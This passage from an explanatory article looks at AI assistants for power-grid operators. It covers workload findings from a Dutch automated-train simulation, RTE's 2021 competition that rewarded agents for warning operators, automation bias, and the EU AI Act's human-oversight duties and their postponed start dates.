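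A single interface makes such tests more important, because one fault can hide information from many applications at once. A partial failure may be even harder to spot, because if only the voltage program stops sending cards, the list gets shorter but otherwise looks normal. Marot and colleagues plan to run the new platform beside the existing system at first. This would provide a backup, but only as long as the company keeps the old alarm list and operators keep looking at it.

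### When automation adds work

New software can also create work if it doesn't fit the systems around it. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of trains that drive themselves while a driver supervises. The 26 participants were seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes for trains) and six network controllers (who change the timetable). They handled the same delays and disruptions first with ordinary trains and then with automated ones.

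With delayed trains, the traffic controllers' average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the network controllers' from 2.2 to 3.3. The increase for controllers was significant. Workload was also higher with automated trains in the disruption scenario, but not significantly.

The extra work came largely from a mismatch with existing procedures. Dutch traffic controllers normally deal with a delay by changing when the software sets a train's route, without changing the timetable. The automated trains followed the timetable, so network controllers had to change it. The trains also kept to planned times to the second, while traffic control planned only to the minute. The traffic management system did not help controllers find or resolve conflicts between trains. Controllers said the new arrangement was unacceptable for daily use.

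The participants found the scenarios easier the second time because they already knew them, which makes the rise in workload more convincing. But the automated trains always came last in the day, many controllers didn't know the area, and the simulator had technical faults. Dressler and colleagues treat the results as early findings about an unfinished system. Better connections between the systems could remove much of the extra work.

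A task-based assistant for grids could have the same problem. If an operator has to copy each decision into two other applications, and each copy takes a minute, 30 cards add an hour of work to a shift. The designers' solution is to connect the applications so that operators enter each decision only once. The Dutch results suggest that companies would also have to agree on who may change what, because connecting the applications doesn't settle whose job it is to revise the plan.

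### Agents trained to warn that they may fail

An assistant would be safer if it could warn operators when not to rely on it. RTE's 2021 grid-control competition rewarded programs for doing this. Each program ran a simulated grid, and if it predicted that it would lose control, it had to send the operator an alarm identifying the area in trouble. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the purpose as keeping the operator in the loop.

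The score combined how well the program ran the grid with how useful its alarms were. An alarm earned the most points if it came at the right time before a failure and named the right area. A program that failed without warning lost points. To discourage constant warnings, the organisers gave each program a limited attention budget. Every alarm used up part of the budget, which refilled slowly, so a program that warned too often could have none left when it needed help.

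The competition is now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced greatly since 2021, but the attention budget is still a useful idea. Most alarm systems don't limit how much of the operator's time they take up, whereas an attention budget treats that time as something the software can use only once.

These warnings are alarms too, and if failures are rare, most of them will be false even when the agent is fairly accurate. Operators may come to distrust them. Operators may also take the absence of a warning as proof that a decision is safe, and miss a failure that the agent didn't predict.

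The warning also has to come early enough. If an operator needs 15 minutes to build up a picture of the grid, a warning five minutes before a failure is too late for a considered response. A program's confidence estimates are likely to be least accurate in situations unlike those it was trained on, which is when the operator most needs the warning.

### Who is responsible?

The operator usually remains responsible even when the software chooses what to show. Some train drivers in the Dutch simulation wanted to see what the automation would do next, such as when it would brake, because they could be blamed for its mistakes. An operator who works from ranked tasks has a similar reason to want to see what the software left out.

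The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas and water. An assistant that recommends remedial actions could qualify, while one that only sorts maintenance notices probably wouldn't. The classification depends on what the system is for and how much a failure could endanger people or the infrastructure.

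The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The design must also let them ignore or override the output and stop the system safely. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs. After an accident, these logs could help investigators work out which cards the operator saw.

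The Act also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A company could therefore meet this requirement and still have operators who miss problems when no card appears. Training operators with some cards deliberately left out would address that weakness more directly.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An assistant that enters service before the duties begin is generally subject to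 them only if its design later changes significantly.
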